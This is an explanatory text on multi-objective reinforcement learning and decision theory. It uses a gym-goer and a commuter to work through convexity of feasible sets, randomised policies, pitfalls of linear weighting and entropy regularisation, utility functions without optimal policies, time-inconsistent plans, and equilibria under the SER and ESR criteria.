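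- Convex preferences, non-convex feasible set. The gym makes her sign up for one activity for the season, and it also offers a combined class worth (2.2, 2.2). The drawing is now three separate dots, with the class just below the line from B to A. The class is best, at 4.84, but she can't reach it by small steps from A or B.
- Non-convex preferences, convex feasible set. The segment is back, but her utility is x² + y², so the curves are arcs around the origin. The midpoint is the part of the segment closest to the origin and scores lowest, at 12.5. Small steps lead away from it to whichever end is nearer.
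- Non-convex preferences, non-convex feasible set. The three dots lie on arcs, with A and B on the outer one at 17 and the class on an inner one at 9.68. Comparing all three finds the best.

The first combination is the easiest to search when the set is large. Suppose the feasible set is convex, preferences are strictly convex, and some feasible Q is better than the current choice P. Then every mixture of P and Q is at least as good as P, and some mixtures very close to P are better. So if a search finds no improvement nearby, it has found the best option. If preferences are convex but not strictly so, a search can get stuck where all the nearby options are equally good, even though a better one exists farther away. The athlete has only three options and can compare them all, so this kind of search isn't needed.

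### Why randomising makes the feasible set convex

Tossing a fair coin once to choose between two policies gives the average of their expected returns. Most learning programs instead search for a stationary policy, which chooses an action at each step with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of expected discounted returns from stationary policies is convex when there are finitely many states and actions. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set could be non-convex.

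One proof, like Skalse and Abate's, describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Averaging these frequencies for two policies also averages their returns. A stationary policy with the averaged frequencies μ takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / (the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b).

These probabilities are generally not the average of the two policies' own probabilities. Suppose the athlete needs one day of rest after a run and three after a heavy lifting session. A run delivers (8, 2), or (4, 1) per day, and a heavy session delivers (4, 16), or (1, 4) per day. If she tosses a fair coin to choose her next session whenever she is rested, the average cycle lasts three days and delivers (6, 9), or (2, 3) per day, which has a utility of 6 under x × y. To reach (2.5, 2.5), she has to run with probability two thirds, because a heavy session takes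 twice as many days as a run, including rest.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula for this adjustment. They study long-run averages in finite processes that settle into one recurring group of states under every stationary policy. The feasible set is then a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each of its corners corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. If utility also rises whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same, any best vector lies on the Pareto front, the set of feasible vectors that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. Such a vector can be achieved by mixing at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, so the athlete, who has two objectives, never needs to mix more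 than two.

### Agents that cannot see the state

An agent may see only an observation, such as a sensor reading, that several states share. It then can't use the construction above, because its choices can't depend on a state it doesn't know. Main and Randour (2026), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, show that it can instead pick a pure policy at random at the start and keep to it. If every policy has finite expected payoffs on d objectives, a mixture of at most d + 1 pure policies achieves any vector of expected payoffs that any policy can achieve. If some expectations are infinite but still well defined, such mixtures can get arbitrarily close.

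The result also covers payoffs that are not sums of rewards, such as the probability of being on time. In Main and Randour's example, a commuter can cycle to work in 30 minutes or try to catch a train during a strike. Each attempt to catch a train takes five minutes and succeeds with probability 1/4, and the train ride takes another five minutes. The commuter wants a low average travel time and a high probability of arriving within 40 minutes.

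| Policy | On time | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying the train | 87% | 25 minutes |
| Try twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 minutes |
| Toss a coin between these two before leaving | 93% | 26.4 minutes |

With a pure policy, the commuter can't both arrive on time more than 90% of the time and average less than 27 minutes, but with the coin toss they can. They also need some memory to count the failed attempts. Even with full information, the feasible set for payoffs this general can have curved edges.

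### The linear-weighting trap

On a convex feasible set, every vector on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum, as Lu and colleagues also prove. But the weights that make a compromise optimal can make many other policies optimal too, so a designer who tries different weights may still not get the agent to find the right compromise.

If fitness has weight w and strength has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 + 3w and B scores 4 − 3w. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them score 2.5, so training may return a pure policy. Its utility under x × y would be 4, while the balanced policy's would be 6.25. At w = 0.51, A scores 2.53 and B scores 2.47, so the only optimal policy is to run every time. No choice of weights makes the balanced policy the only optimal one.

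Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in the general case. Almost all weights lead to a corner of the feasible set, and the rest make every point on an edge or face optimal. Many learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which makes corner solutions even more likely.

### Breaking the tie with a concave term

Their remedy is to add αf(π(s)) to every objective at each step, where π(s) is the list of action probabilities in the current state. The function f is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, and the positive number α sets the strength of the effect. In their algorithm f is entropy, a measure of randomness. If the athlete runs with probability t, it equals

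−t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t),

which is highest at t = ½. With equal weights, the score for one session becomes 2.5 plus α times this quantity, so the coin toss is now the only optimum. For other weights, the best probability of running is 1/(1 + e^(−(6w − 3)/α)), which changes smoothly with w instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

The table gives the athlete's utility under x × y when training finds the optimum for each combination.

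| Weight on fitness | No added term | α = 0.02 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 to 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.51 | 4 | 4.41 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.34 | 6.17 |

The added term rewards randomness, and a fair coin toss happens to maximise x × y in this gym. If the athlete's utility were x × y², she should run in two sessions out of nine, for an average of (1.67, 3.33) and a utility of 18.5. But equal weights would still give a fair coin toss, with a utility of 15.6. At α = 0.2, a weight of about 0.458 on fitness would give the right mixture. The designer therefore still has to try many weights and score each resulting average with the real utility function. Lu and colleagues' agent takes the weights as an input, so the designer can do this without retraining it.

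A large α also makes the agent spend time on bad actions because they add randomness. Suppose the athlete can also sit on a bench, which is worth (0, 0). With equal weights and α = 0.8, she would choose the bench in about 2% of sessions, and her utility would fall to 5.98. Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a simulated hopping robot. Raising α made training faster and more stable, but at 0.8, the highest value they tried, final performance dropped.

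The algorithm did better than the alternatives on all four simulated robots tested, and its results varied much less between runs, which is evidence that the added term stabilises training. But the scores were weighted sums of the objectives at randomly chosen weights, so the experiments don't test how well the algorithm finds the best compromise for a function like x × y.

### Letting the weights follow the utility function

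Alternatively, the search can recalculate the weights as it proceeds, using the slopes of the utility function at the current average. For x × y, the weight on fitness is the current strength and the weight on strength is the current fitness. An athlete who always runs is at (4, 1), so the weights are 1 and 4. Running scores 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 and lifting scores 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17, so she should mix in some lifting. At (3.4, 1.6), lifting still scores higher, with 15.2 against 9.8 for running. At (2.5, 2.5), the two score the same, so the search stops.

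When the weights tie, the search keeps the current mixture instead of switching to whichever pure policy those weights return. For a smooth quasi-concave function whose slopes are not all zero, any stopping point on a convex feasible set is optimal. This guarantee fails for x² + y². Its slopes are also equal at (2.5, 2.5), so a search that starts there stops at once, even though that is the worst point on the segment.

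A search that has no utility function and accepts only changes that harm no objective can also stop too early. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states that are equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. In one state the agent chooses between (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the other between (10, 1) and (5, 2). If the agent picks at random in both, its long-run average is (5.25, 2.25).

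| Change to the policy | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| Choose (1, 5) 70% of the time | (4.85, 2.65) |
| Choose (10, 1) 70% of the time | (5.75, 2.15) |
| Make both changes | (5.35, 2.55) |

Each change alone improves one objective and worsens the other, but together they improve both. The agent gains by pursuing each objective in the state where doing so reduces the other least.

### Compromises that no weights can find

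Designers sometimes insist on deterministic policies because they are easier to check and explain. The feasible set is then a collection of separate points, and linear weighting can miss the best one, as in the taxi example. In the gym with the combined class worth (2.2, 2.2), the class scores 2.2 under any weights that add up to 1. The better of A and B always scores at least 2.5, so no choice of weights selects the class, even though x × y ranks it above both.

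Linear weighting with non-negative weights can never select a pure option if and only if some mixture of the other options is better on every objective. Here the even mixture of A and B, at (2.5, 2.5), beats the class on both objectives. If the athlete may randomise and only her season's average matters, she loses nothing by overlooking the class. She does worse without it if she may not randomise, or under ESR, where the class scores 4.84 and a coin toss between A and B scores only 4. Before using linear weighting, a designer should therefore check whether the mixture that rules out an option is an acceptable substitute for it.

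### When a pure option is always best

If the utility function is quasi-convex, the athlete has no reason to randomise even under SER. Its value at a mixture of two vectors is never above the higher of its values at the two ends. Applying this repeatedly gives, for any shares t₁, …, tₘ that add up to 1,

u(t₁P₁ + … + tₘPₘ) ≤ the highest of u(P₁), …, u(Pₘ).

So one of the pure options is at least as good as any mixture of them. Röpke and colleagues use this to prove that a player with such a function always has a pure best reply to the other players' strategies. The same argument applies to an agent acting alone. Under ESR, some pure option is always best for any utility function.

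The search can then ignore mixtures. If the utility function also rises with every objective, some corner of the feasible set on the Pareto front is best. In Luo and Pappas's setting, every such corner maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives for some positive weights, so a designer can collect these corners by trying different weights, then score each with the utility function.

Searching by small steps is less reliable because it can stop at an option that isn't the best. Suppose lifting delivers (1, 5) instead of (1, 4), and utility is x² + y². Always running scores 17 and always lifting scores 26. An athlete who starts by running in 80% of her sessions scores 14.8. Running a little more raises her score, so she ends up always running. Utility is lowest at 68% running, so if she had started below that, she would have ended up always lifting.

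Checking every corner takes too long in a large problem. Even ten states with three actions each give 59,049 deterministic policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, criticise methods that try one set of weights after another, because it is hard to tell how close their results come to the true front. Luo and Pappas's analysis suggests a more systematic search that moves from one corner of the front to the next, since neighbouring corners correspond to policies that differ in exactly one state. In the ten-state example, each corner has at most 20 neighbours on the front.

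### Utility functions with no best policy

Some searches fail because there is nothing to find. In Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the question was which utility functions have an optimal policy at all. Rodriguez-Soto later gave a simple example of one that doesn't. An agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its utility under SER is

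u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is greater than 0.

If the agent chooses (1, 0) with probability p, its average is (p, 1 − p). For any positive p, its utility is 2 − p/2, so a smaller positive p is always better. But at p = 0 the extra point disappears and the utility is only 1. The agent can get as close to a utility of 2 as it likes without reaching it.

This function rises with both objectives and, for non-negative amounts, gives convex preferences. The feasible set is a straight segment, which is also convex, so convex preferences and a convex feasible set together don't guarantee that a best policy exists. The practical loss can be small, since p = 0.01 gives 1.995. But a program may keep lowering p until it rounds to 0, which loses almost a full point. The designer can avoid this by awarding the extra point only when x is at least 0.01, which makes p = 0.01 the best choice. The problem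 doesn't arise under ESR, because (1, 0) scores 1.5 and (0, 1) scores 1.

Rodriguez-Soto proves that if there are finitely many states and actions, a continuous utility function has a best policy from any given state. This is because the expected returns form a closed and bounded set, one that includes its edges and doesn't extend forever, and a continuous function reaches its highest value on such a set. The best policy can be stationary, so under SER the agent gains nothing from memory. A discontinuous utility function can also have a best policy, as the version with the 0.01 threshold shows.

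Main and Randour prove that the set of expected payoffs is also closed in finite partially observed processes if each payoff is a continuous function of the run. Continuity here means, roughly, that differences late enough in the run hardly change the payoff, as with discounted totals. A continuous function of expected discounted totals therefore has a best policy in these processes too, though the policy may need memory.

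### Best plans that change between states

A policy that is best from the starting state may no longer look best from a later one. Rodriguez-Soto illustrates this with a utility function that measures distance to a target of (3.5, 20):

u(x, y) = −max{|3.5 − x|, |20 − y|/19}.

The agent first collects (1, 0) without making a choice. In the second state it chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), and then the run ends.

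| Choice in the second state | Total from the start | Utility from the start | Total from the second state | Utility from the second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

At the start, the better plan is to take (2, 20). In the second state, an agent that considers only what is still to come prefers (3, 1). If it switches to (3, 1), its total utility is −1 instead of −0.5.

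Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under SER, the best probability of taking (2, 20) is ¾ from the start and ¼ from the second state. Convex preferences don't remove it either, since this function is concave and so already gives convex preferences. The agent can avoid the problem by keeping to its original plan, or by remembering the (1, 0) it has already collected and counting it in the total.

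Using a smooth utility function doesn't prevent this. In the same two-state problem, √(x² + 1) + y/20 is smooth and increases with both objectives for positive amounts, but it favours (3, 1) from the start and (2, 20) from the second state. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a single deterministic policy is best from every state if the utility function is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as e^(2x + y). For these functions, any policy that is best from the start is also best from every later state that the agent might reach. With other functions, such a policy may exist in a particular problem, but the designer has to check.

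### Several agents

When several agents choose at once, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. Röpke and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under SER if the utility functions are continuous and quasi-concave. They treat each way of randomising as a single choice in a game with a continuous range of choices. Each player's utility in this game is continuous, and it is quasi-concave in her own choice because mixing two of her strategies averages their objective vectors. An existing theorem guarantees an equilibrium in games of this kind.

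Continuity alone isn't enough. In Röpke and colleagues' counterexample, both players have the strictly convex utility function x² + y². One player chooses the row and the other the column, and each cell gives the row player's vector first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| Bottom | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

The row player scores 4 at top left and bottom right, and 1 in the other two cells. The column player's scores are the reverse. From top left, the column player switches to right. The row player then switches to bottom, the column player to left and the row player back to top, so no cell is stable.

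In an ordinary game, the players could settle this by randomising. Under SER, neither wants to. Suppose the column player chooses left with probability q. Top then gives the row player an average of (1 + q, 0), and bottom gives (0, 2 − q). If she plays top with probability p, her utility is

p²(1 + q)² + (1 − p)²(2 − q)².

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this is less than the larger of (1 + q)² and (2 − q)², so she prefers a pure choice. At q = ½, for example, top and bottom each score 2.25, but an even mixture scores 1.125. The same holds for the column player, whose averages are (2 − p, 0) for left and (0, 1 + p) for right. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because any equilibrium would have to be pure and no pure one exists.

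Changing either the utility function or the criterion restores an equilibrium. With x × y, each player's best reply is to choose each option half the time, whatever the other does, so both doing this is an equilibrium. With x² + y² under ESR, the same pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because randomising no longer lowers anyone's score.

A game may have equilibria under both criteria but none in common. In another game from Röpke and colleagues, both players receive the vector (1, 0) if both choose the first option, (0, 1) if they choose differently, and (−10, 0) if both choose the second. Each player has the utility function 0.1x + max{0, x} × max{0, y}.

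Under ESR, the first option is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose it, and each gets a utility of 0.1. This is not an equilibrium under SER, because a player whose partner always chooses the first option does better by choosing it only 55% of the time, which gives an average of (0.55, 0.45) and a utility of about 0.30. Her partner still does best by always choosing the first option, so this new pair of strategies is an equilibrium under SER.
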